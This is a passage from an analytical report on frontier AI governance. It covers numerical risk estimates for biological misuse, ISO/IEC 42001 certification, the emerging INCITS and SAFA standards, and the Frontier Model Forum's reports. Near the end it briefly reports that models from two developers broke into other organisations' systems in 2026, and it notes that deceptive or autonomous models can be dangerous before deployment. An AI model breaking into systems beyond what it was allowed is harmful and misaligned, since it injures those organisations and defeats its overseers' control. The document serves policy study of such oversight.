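| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | Very few past cases |
| Chance of success with the model's full help | 5 in 10,000 | Trials of some steps, but not of a whole attack |
| Share of attempts that get past the model's safeguards | 10% | Tests against known methods of attack |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 10,000 | Scenarios and expert judgement |

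Full help from the model adds 4 in 10,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. Without safeguards, the expected extra harm is 10 × 0.0004 × 10,000 = 40 deaths a year. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten reduce this to 4.

If the developer's criterion, also invented, is no more than one extra expected death a year, the model fails, and its safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of attempts for it to pass. The method's main attraction is that a developer can use an estimate of risk to work out how good the safeguards have to be, whereas a capability threshold can show only that a model needs them.

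"Expected" here means an average, so four expected deaths a year would mean no extra deaths in almost every year and, about once in 2,500 years, an additional attack that killed 10,000 people. Many people would consider that worse than four separate deaths every year, but multiplying severity by likelihood gives the same result for both.

Developers can measure only some of the values in the table. They can test how much a model helps with particular tasks, although the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported still produced ambiguous results. They can also attack their own safeguards, but *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) notes that many such controls are too new to have a record in real use. Nobody can yet measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die in one that has never happened. If each of those two guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate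 ranges from 0.04 to 400 deaths a year, or from far below the criterion to 400 times the criterion.

The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose rival models already raise a novice's chance of success to 4 in 10,000. The new model then adds only 1 in 10,000, and with the same safeguards the estimate falls to exactly one death a year. The model now passes, although it is no safer than before. If several developers in turn used their rivals' latest models as the baseline, they would create the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

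### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of numerical criteria want AI companies to work more like airlines and nuclear operators. Campos and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which supplied the criteria Stelling and colleagues used to score company policies.

One reason to estimate risk numerically is that capability thresholds don't tie safeguards to a particular accident or attack, which makes the safeguards hard to justify. Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who reach different answers with the table above can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the strength of the filters, whereas experts who disagree only about whether help is "substantial" may never find out why.

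In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of danger. Loss of control over AI has no relevant historical record, and harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a probability and a severity. ISO also cautions that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, and it recommends combining techniques.

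Numbers can also be manipulated. In the biological example, reducing the guess from ten attempts a year to two would cut the estimate from 4 deaths to 0.8, which meets the criterion, and testing the model could not show that the lower guess was wrong.

Aviation is a limited precedent for relying on numbers. The FAA calls its probability ranges "aids to engineering judgment" and generally considers quantitative analysis alone insufficient. It separately requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. It also considers it currently infeasible to quantify the probability of errors by crew or maintenance staff. In the biological example, the outcome depends almost entirely on what people decide to do, and an attacker, unlike a pilot who makes a mistake, is trying to defeat the safeguards.

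A numerical limit therefore makes more sense for parts of the problem that a developer can test repeatedly, such as how often a filter misses a known type of dangerous request. For the overall risk, a published range with its assumptions would convey the uncertainty better than a single pass mark. *Open Problems* describes a method along these lines proposed by Murray and colleagues. They choose representative scenarios, break each one into steps, estimate a baseline without AI, use test results to help estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk. Cyberattacks are probably a better place to start than biological weapons, because they happen often enough for researchers to correct the estimates using data from real attacks.

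### Where frontier practice departs from established practice

*Open Problems* lists unresolved questions and deliberately offers no solutions. It sorts the questions into three groups: those on which experts lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies have not applied what is already agreed. Using capabilities as a stand-in for risk falls into the second group. Capability tests measure what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who can use it, what tools they connect to it and what other defences exist.

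Comparing a model with its rivals has a precedent in European transport regulation, which includes the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The problem in AI is that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, earlier years, their own previous models and competitors' models, and some of these baselines change over time.

AI developers also tend to judge each danger separately, while established risk management includes methods for combining risks into a judgement about the whole system. A model just below its thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would pass all three, but company frameworks often leave open whether the combined risk is acceptable. They also often omit the safety margin that the EU code requires.

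Guide 51 also ranks safeguards. Designers should first make the product inherently safer, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to users, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For a language model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the closest thing to inherently safe design. Early research suggests that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer following Guide 51 would therefore have to consider filtering its biological training data before relying on filters that block dangerous requests.

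AI companies tend to fall short of the standards, but outside testing is a partial exception. IEC 31010, a companion standard on techniques for assessing risk, calls for "independent review processes" to check an analysis. But risk-management standards offer little guidance on how to make reviewers independent, so AI developers and their testers have had to work out how much access reviewers need, who pays them and whether they can publish criticism.

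### Who should do the assessment?

Several researchers have tried to combine the two traditions. Campos and colleagues did so in their framework, and Barrett and colleagues (2025) did so in a standards profile, a guide to applying risk-management standards to general-purpose AI. In their comparison, Ziosi and colleagues (2025) recommended that future standards keep the developers' triggers for deeper testing and specify in advance which actions a test result can lead to, including stopping development. They also wanted developers to justify each threshold and connect it to severity and likelihood.

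Someone must still decide how much risk is too much. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the committee drafting a standard can assess known hazards itself and write the result into the standard, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 leave it to the organisation. A committee that assessed biological misuse itself could set one threshold for every developer that wanted to conform.

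It would first have to agree on figures like those in the table, or on an ability that could stand in for them, and many of its members might work for the companies concerned. Another difficulty is that ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026. The standard could address this by fixing the maximum risk and the method of estimating it, and leaving dangerous abilities to a separate list that changes more often.

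## ISO/IEC 42001: what a certified AI management system does and does not require

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make recommendations that an organisation may decline, so an auditor cannot hold it to them. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is stricter in form because its main clauses use "shall", and a developer that ignores one can fail an audit. ISO/IEC published the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted the same text as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, so a hospital with a scheduling tool and a developer of frontier models can seek the same certificate.

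### Seven clauses and 38 controls

The requirements are in seven clauses, which follow a template common to ISO's management-system standards. A company already certified for information security will recognise most of them.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Consider what its AI systems are for and whose expectations matter, and decide which activities the management system covers |
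| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives; define how it will assess risks, treat them, and assess effects on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments it planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
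| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups. Some concern the organisation, such as a process for staff to report concerns. Others concern the AI system, such as criteria for testing it, a deployment plan and a plan for telling users about incidents.

An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies what it included and left out. It can exclude any control its risk assessment does not call for, and it can add its own. Annex B gives guidance on each control, but the organisation can depart from that guidance without explaining why. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

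### The clauses closest to a company framework

A capability threshold would go in Clause 6. The organisation must set risk criteria that help in "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but the standard does not specify which risks are acceptable. A developer could adopt Anthropic's biological threshold as its criterion, or a threshold that only a far more dangerous model would cross.

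The rules for assessing risk are firmer. The organisation must analyse consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must also design the process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement is the closest the standard comes to what British officials wanted in 2023, which was thresholds that different observers would agree on. An auditor could object under it if a developer never defined "substantial help" and two of its teams reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

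After choosing its safeguards, the organisation must get "designated management" to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The standard sets no upper limit on the risk those managers may accept.

A separate impact assessment covers how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect people and societies. The standard does not mention biological weapons, and the examples of social harm in Annex B tend to be harms such as election misinformation and unfair access to loans. However, a frontier developer could hardly leave biological misuse out of the assessment, because it has already foreseen such misuse in its own safety framework. The developer must consider the results in its risk assessment but does not have to publish them.

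ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The organisation sets the intervals and decides what to monitor, how and when. A new frontier model would probably count as a significant change, but a fourfold rise in training compute might not unless the developer's procedures defined it as one.

The clause on correcting failures is the most demanding of these. It applies to a "nonconformity", which means a failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar failures exist elsewhere, review whether the remedy worked, and keep records of all this. The clause applies if a developer skips a test that its procedures call for, but not if the test shows that a model can help build a weapon.

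### The invented clause in a management system

A developer could include all of the invented clause from the first section in a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows one way to do this. The records in it are examples of what an auditor could reasonably ask to see, not a list from the standard.

| Part of the invented clause | Where it goes | Records for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
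| Test before deployment and at each fourfold rise in compute | Testing procedure and schedule of risk assessments | Log of training compute; dated test results; the assessments that followed |
| Substantial help to a novice with a biological weapon | Risk criteria | Definition of "substantial"; comparison of each model's results with it |
| No deployment until outside testers confirm the safeguards | Release criteria in the deployment plan | The testers' report; the signed release decision |
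| Stop training if the weights are not secure | Risk treatment plan and security controls | Security assessments; decisions to continue or stop |
| The clause as a whole | AI policy and statement of applicability | Approved policy; names of those responsible; internal audits; management reviews; corrective actions |

Suppose the compute log shows that a training run passed the first fourfold mark on 3 March and the second on 20 May, but the test results are dated 5 March and 30 June. The second test was almost six weeks late. An auditor who compared the two records would report a nonconformity, and the developer would have to find out why the test was late. A published safety framework alone doesn't give outsiders the chance to notice such a delay.

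However, the auditor would have no grounds to object if the developer had chosen a hundredfold interval and kept to it. The novice, the biological weapon and the outside testers are in the policy only because the developer chose to include them. A much weaker policy, also invented, could conform equally well: "We will assess AI risks every year and before significant changes, compare them with our risk criteria, and obtain management approval for any risk that remains."

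### How a developer gets a certificate

Certifiers follow two further standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1, for auditing management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of their rules. The process runs as follows:

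1. **Scope.** The developer states what it wants certified. The certifier must make sure that this includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.
2. **Stage 1 audit.** Auditors study the documents and judge whether the developer is ready.
3. **Stage 2 audit.** They check whether the system works in practice, by interviewing staff, watching processes and examining samples of records.
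4. **Decision.** People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must first verify that the developer has fixed any major nonconformity; for a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
5. **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a calendar year, the first time within twelve months. In the third year they carry out a recertification audit.

The independence rules for certifiers are stricter than most commitments that company frameworks make about outside reviewers. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not do their internal audits. A certifier can be accountable to more than one national accreditation body. BSI (2026), which both writes standards and certifies companies, announced in March that American, British and Dutch bodies have now accredited it for ISO/IEC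 42001.

Technical competence may be a weaker point. Every auditor must know about AI, and the team must be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the relevant part of the management system. The certifier decides what other expertise the audit needs, and the examples in the rules are fields such as language processing and fraud detection. A team could therefore be well qualified to check that a biological test took place but unable to tell whether it was a good test. The team may bring in technical experts, but the rules in the checklist do not specifically require one in biosecurity.

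### Deploying above the threshold

In a second version of the invented case, the model crosses the biological threshold, the outside testers report that its safeguards fail, and the developer deploys it anyway after its managers sign a record accepting the risk. Whether the developer keeps its certificate depends mostly on what it had written beforehand.

If the developer's rule had no exceptions, the deployment broke it, even though managers signed off. The stage 2 audit is partly meant to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", and the criteria for later audits also include the developer's own processes. An auditor who found the deployment should report a nonconformity, which the developer would then have to explain and correct within a set time. The developer could withdraw the model, but it could also propose rewriting the rule to allow exceptions,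 and the auditor isn't allowed to recommend a particular solution. If the failure were serious enough to threaten the certificate, someone at the certifier other than the auditors would review whether the developer could keep it. The developer could therefore lose its certificate, but it could well keep it without withdrawing the model.

If the policy already allowed managers to make exceptions, the developer would probably keep its certificate. Annex B recommends that an AI policy include "processes for handling deviations and exceptions to policy". The developer would need to show that it had assessed the risk, compared it with its risk criteria and obtained approval from the right people, but no clause forbids those people to approve a catastrophic risk.

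The developer could also raise its threshold shortly before the release. The standard requires only that the developer change its management system "in a planned manner". The guidance on systems that fail their tests likewise allows an organisation to reconsider its performance requirements, though it should also consider how to address the impact on people.

An auditor would still have some grounds to object. Treatment options have to be "appropriate", and if managers approved every model that crossed the threshold, the criteria would hardly distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. But to argue this, the auditor would need evidence of a pattern of decisions and would have to be willing to challenge senior managers' judgement, which is much harder than reporting a missing signature.

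The auditors could not stop the release either. If they find signs of an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor must tell the client and, if possible, the certifier. The audit may then be changed or ended. NABCB's checklist also requires a certifier to get the client's written consent before telling anyone else what it found, with limited exceptions such as a legal duty to disclose.

A milder version of this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause after holding its certificate for about a year. ISO/IEC 42001 did not require it to keep the stronger promise.

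### Which developers hold certificates

Most of the certificates that large AI companies have announced cover named products:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. The certifier was Schellman, which has American accreditation. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which developers use its models.
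- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system covering the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", and displays a badge for the certificate. It gives no date or certifier. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a third-party tracker and not a strong source, had the certificate on its list by 10 June 2026.
- **Google.** Manfra (2024), the head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced that division's certificate in December 2024. Google Cloud now lists its cloud platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
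- **Amazon.** AWS, the company's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.
- **Microsoft.** Microsoft (2025) reported a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

The Amazon certificate and Google's original one predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the certifiers issued them before the specific rules for AI audits existed.

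It is harder to tell whether any of these certificates covers the training or internal use of frontier models. OpenAI's wording comes closest, since it refers to "models" and describes the company as an "AI producer" as well as an "AI provider". In the standard, producers include those who develop and test AI, while providers supply AI products or services. The producer role suggests that training is in scope, but the wording doesn't mention unreleased models or those that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows business customers which audits cover which products, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. IBM, by comparison, has a certificate that names its Granite language models.

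A certificate for a product should still cover some of the work behind it, because the scope has to include the significant processes and risks. Auditors of the Gemini app would have reason to ask how Google tests the model it runs on. They would have much less reason to ask about a model that is not yet in any product, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in summer 2026 showed that some of the danger comes from such models.

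The standard also allows part of a company to count as the "organisation", in which case "top management" means whoever runs that part. A cloud division could therefore have an excellent management system while another part of the company decided whether a new model had crossed a critical capability threshold.

### What the certificate is evidence of

The case for certification is that it requires things company frameworks often leave to goodwill. Clients must give auditors access to all relevant processes, records and staff, and the auditors return every year, whether or not the company thinks a review is warranted. Of the three leading developers' frameworks, only Anthropic's schedules a regular outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. A certified developer must also name the people responsible and trace failures to their causes. If a company such as Naver wrote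 its promised testing intervals into its management system, an annual audit could check whether it kept to them.

These benefits would be greatest for developers that have published no safety framework. Certification would at least require them to decide which risks they accept and record who accepted each one.

Critics are right that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process and not a safe product, and certifiers acknowledge this limit. EY CertifyPoint (2026), on a certificate it issued to Google under ISO's older standard for quality management, disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance and adds that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products or services". The same limit applies to AI certificates. When AWS reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had ended with "no findings", customers could learn from this that the auditors had found no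 failed requirement in what they examined, but not how dangerous the models on Bedrock were.

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic was certified at the time, and so was OpenAI if the tracker is right. A customer or a government should therefore not take the certificate as evidence that a developer can contain its models. The incidents don't prove that either management system failed, since certification was never a guarantee against them and the models may have been outside the certified scope. A fairer test of the standard would be whether the next audits led to lasting corrections, but audit reports go to the client and not to the public.

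Auditing companies against their own rules may also discourage specific rules. A developer that promises a test at every fourfold rise in compute risks a nonconformity if it misses one, a risk it could almost entirely avoid by promising tests "as appropriate" instead. If customers look only for the certificate, the vaguer promise brings the same commercial benefit. Certifiers can't correct this by being stricter, because they have to audit against the text they are given. If a standard set a capability threshold, a testing interval or a halt condition for every developer, certifiers could also check those at the same annual visits.

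## The frontier AI standard now being drafted, and who is writing it

A US committee has started work on a standard that could set a capability threshold, a testing interval or a halt condition for every frontier developer. On 16 June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names the project INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is accredited by ANSI to write American standards. The "202x" is probably a placeholder for the year of publication.

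The standard's scope is close to that of a company safety framework. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, "across the full risk management lifecycle". This is much narrower than the scope of ISO/IEC 42001.

ANSI did not publish a draft, a timetable or a list of committee members with its invitation. It quoted Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs the company CertientAI, and Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole was also due to moderate a session on the project at ANSI's summit in Denver in July, with experts from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST, and a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

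ANSI also left open whether the text will contain requirements or recommendations. Israni promised "essential guardrails", but the word "framework" in the title would fit either. If the committee uses "should" throughout, the text will contain no requirements that a developer could fail to meet.

### From an American draft to an international standard

ANSI is the American member of ISO, and the INCITS committee on AI also prepares the American position in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The American drafters are therefore well placed to take their text to the international level, and they can do so in two ways.

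On the ordinary route, a national body proposes a project and SC 42's members vote on whether to start it. Experts then write working drafts, the subcommittee comments on a committee draft, and the national bodies vote on a draft international standard, a process that usually takes about three years. On the fast track, a national body submits an existing standard and the members go straight to the vote on the draft, which can cut the time to roughly a year. Two-thirds of the participating members must still vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against, so a text could fail if other countries thought American companies had written it for themselves.

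If the American committee took two years, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would finish in mid-2028. An ISO/IEC version could then follow in about mid-2029 on the fast track or mid-2031 on the ordinary route. By comparison, Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026.

This difference in speed is a good reason to keep descriptions of particular abilities out of the main text, because they go out of date quickly. It is a much weaker reason to leave out testing intervals and halt conditions, because a rule that a developer must test a model before using it internally, or stop if its safeguards fail, would not need rewriting every time models improved.

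SC 42 has two related projects of its own. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI, covers how to assess generative systems that answer prompts in text, and a newer work item covers the safety of AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers may run and score the same benchmark differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A common testing method would make the results comparable, but it would not establish what score is too high.

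### The industry's route into the standard

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, included support for "industry best practices and standards" among the Forum's aims. Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum's current work programme, *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, includes writing standardised testing protocols and reporting requirements.

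In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published four reports on how its members carry out their safety frameworks, covering testing, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. It added a fifth, on cyber risks, in February 2026. The Forum said the series was meant to inform people about current practice and to "support efforts to develop standards" for it.

The testing report is a good example of what the companies can contribute. It describes three kinds of assessment:

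- **Relative.** Testers compare a new model's scores with those of a model they already consider safe. The tests are mostly automated and take days.
- **Bottleneck.** Testers look for an ability that experts think attackers currently lack, such as skill in the laboratory. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.
- **Threat simulation.** Novices attempt a simulated version of a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure the difference. These studies cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically and not for every release.

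A committee without this knowledge could easily set a deadline that no serious test could meet. The Forum also acknowledges that autonomous or deceptive models, and models whose weights someone might steal, can be dangerous before deployment. However, it recommends no interval between tests, and it says the report lacks detailed guidance on when a capability becomes "concerning enough to warrant additional safeguards". The committee would learn a lot from the report about measuring dangerous abilities, but very little about where to set the limit.

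In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (2024) also commented on a US government draft, a guide from NIST's AI Safety Institute about the misuse of powerful models. It asked NIST to clarify whether the guide's advice to compare a model with alternative tools amounted to a "marginal risk" approach, an approach the Forum considered appropriate for dangers such as biological weapons. It also asked for a clearer warning that publishing every detail of a test could help attackers or spoil the test, and suggested publishing only some of the questions.

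The following April, the Frontier Model Forum listed that NIST guide among the sources for its own testing report. Five months later, it commented on NIST's outline of a standard for testing AI (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It recommended that NIST draw on the testing report and the rest of the series, and that the result feed into SC 42's work.

This is legitimate, since agencies ask for comments and a published letter is better than a private conversation. But someone who later finds the same idea in a Forum report, a NIST draft and an ISO standard might mistake one source for three independent ones.

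The concept of marginal risk could spread in this way. In June 2025 the Forum warned that the concept could lead to "risk creep". Three months later, the Forum asked NIST to elaborate on marginal risk in the testing standard and did not repeat the warning.

### What the Forum's summary averages away

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) discusses the baseline against which a developer measures the danger its model adds, in a passage that can be compared directly with the frameworks it summarises. According to the report's opening summary, developers "navigate between two different approaches": a standard fixed at one date, or marginal risk, which changes as other models and tools appear. The body of the report gives the positions of all six members at the time.

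| Member | Baseline in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023 for a model without safeguards. It could reconsider its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, but would stay more conservative than the rival and press for regulation |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, if it confirmed that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival |
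| Google | Use of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones |
| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including models anyone can download |
| Meta | Only "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, cannot achieve |
| Amazon | "Material" help beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to respond to a careless rival, but promised to remain more careful than the rival. The front summary omits these conditions, so a committee that took only the two approaches from the report could write a standard that lets a developer move its baseline without promising anything in return.

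The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. This would be weaker than the two companies' promises if the baseline is the least careful developer, because developers would have to be only as protective as that developer, not "more protective". If the baseline is the average developer, it could be stricter.

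The report's wording on halts also varies. The front summary refers to thresholds for deciding when developers "should pause or otherwise restrict" their work, while the introduction states that development "may be paused". OpenAI's framework is firmer and requires a halt at its Critical level.

The Forum presents the report as a survey and publishes its members' differences, so a committee that treated the summary as an agreed rule would be mainly at fault.

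### If the committee copied the reports

In an ISO-style standard, "may" expresses only permission, so a clause under which a developer "may" pause would allow it to do something it can already do. The next table applies the Forum's wording to the invented clause from the first section.

| Part of the invented clause | Forum's wording | Effect if a standard copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial help to a novice with a biological weapon | Abilities that "could potentially enable extreme harms" without more safeguards | The developer decides which abilities count |
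| No deployment with unconfirmed safeguards; no training with insecure weights | Deployment or development "may be paused" | No duty to stop |
| Test before deployment and at each fourfold rise in compute | Many developers "may also prespecify" gains in performance or timeframes that trigger fuller tests | No fixed interval |
| Outside testers confirm the safeguards | Third-party assessments "where appropriate" | The developer decides when outsiders are needed |

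The last row comes from the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment. The Forum writes that outside assessments can complement internal processes but "do not replace" them, and that it is describing practice because prescribed standards do not yet exist. It says outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, review its methods, check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, or try to break the safeguards with their own methods. A committee could turn each of these into a requirement, such as "The developer shall have an independent assessor repeat any test whose result falls close to a threshold." This example is invented, but the Forum notes that repeating tests is helpful in such cases.

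A standard using the Forum's general wording could read: "Developers should identify abilities that could enable extreme harm, test for them at suitable times, and engage outside assessors where appropriate. They may pause development or deployment until safeguards are in place." All six members could probably have conformed to this in 2025 without changing anything.

### A standards body of the companies' own

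While INCITS assembles its committee, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a separate organisation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that their leaders started from different positions in July 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for selling a model.

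The companies' joint plan is closest to Hassabis's idea, but without the federal oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in September. OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

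*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), the fullest account of the second report, describes a White House draft order for a joint public and private regulator that stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

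SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, according to 李. The Seoul text did not explain this. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already does some testing but may not have the resources to do all of it. The group was discussing Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and others for scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

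The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. A voluntary SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor, so a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the body's enforcement powers were still undefined and that Bill Gates had just called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

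Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA could be too hard on outsiders. Its first round of reviews would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then face rules written by their largest competitors. If the tests suited the founders' products and budgets, SAFA would be lenient with its founders and a barrier to everyone else.

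### How state laws could make the wording matter

An American standard could affect company frameworks long before ISO votes on it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A finished INCITS text would be a national standard, and SAFA's rules might count as best practice even if no public committee had approved them.

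Senate Bill 53 does not require developers to conform to any particular standard, so a developer that has to describe how it uses standards will find it easiest to adopt one that already matches its policy. If the INCITS text made outside testing optional, a company could replace a firm promise of outside testing with the standard's wording and truthfully report that it had incorporated a national standard. It would have a legal reason to prefer the looser wording, because it must comply with whatever it publishes.

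*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors prefer criteria they can apply to every client, so they would probably use a national standard if one existed by then. If that standard were weak, auditors would have few grounds to object, and a clean audit could make the standard's terms look like the accepted norm.

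Company frameworks already influence legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes laws using them "as a source and point of reference". CIO Dive reported that OpenAI, in turn, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to California's law and the EU code. A strong standard could likewise raise the level of every framework. It would help most with developers whose current policies are thin, because they would have to explain publicly how they had used a text much stricter than their own.

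The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a more direct solution: having the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. This would remove the incentive to choose the weakest text available. Someone would still have to write those standards, though, and Congress might well borrow from whatever INCITS had finished.

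### Which parts should companies write?

Companies have a strong claim to help write the standard because they have the unreleased models, have run more of these tests than anyone else, and know which ones give misleading results. The Forum's testing report explains, for example, that testers need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals can hide what it can do, and that a benchmark may reveal little about a model early in training. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want fast-changing industry practice to develop alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a "race to the bottom".

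Developers also have a clear conflict of interest. A developer that helps set a threshold knows roughly how its next model will score. Even in good faith, it may prefer a threshold that the model won't cross, or consider a test too crude if it would delay the model's launch.

ANSI's procedures offer some protection. Committees must be open to anyone the standard would materially affect, no single interest should dominate, and the committee must invite public comment and respond to objections. These rules are stronger than any reported so far for SAFA. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a company affected by the standard can pay several employees to attend, while a university or small charity may struggle to send one person.

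It would make sense for companies to lead on test methods and for outsiders to decide how much risk is acceptable, when tests are due and who checks the results. The Forum accepts part of this in its thresholds report, which says that decisions about acceptable risk require "inclusive public discourse" and cannot rest with developers alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, also recommends that governments build on industry's standards "while retaining authority over requirements", and that they require government testing before the most advanced models are released.

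INCITS's process has no such division, because one committee writes the whole text. The standard could still require every developer to set testing intervals, stop at a stated threshold and submit to outside checks, while leaving a public authority to set the threshold. Without such an authority, developers would set the threshold themselves, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

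## Two agreements of late 2026: the White House commitment and the Dumfries House Principles

The American standard will probably take years to write, but two much shorter texts have appeared in the meantime. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an agreement at the White House on safety controls. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles had called in Scotland.

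### One document, two titles

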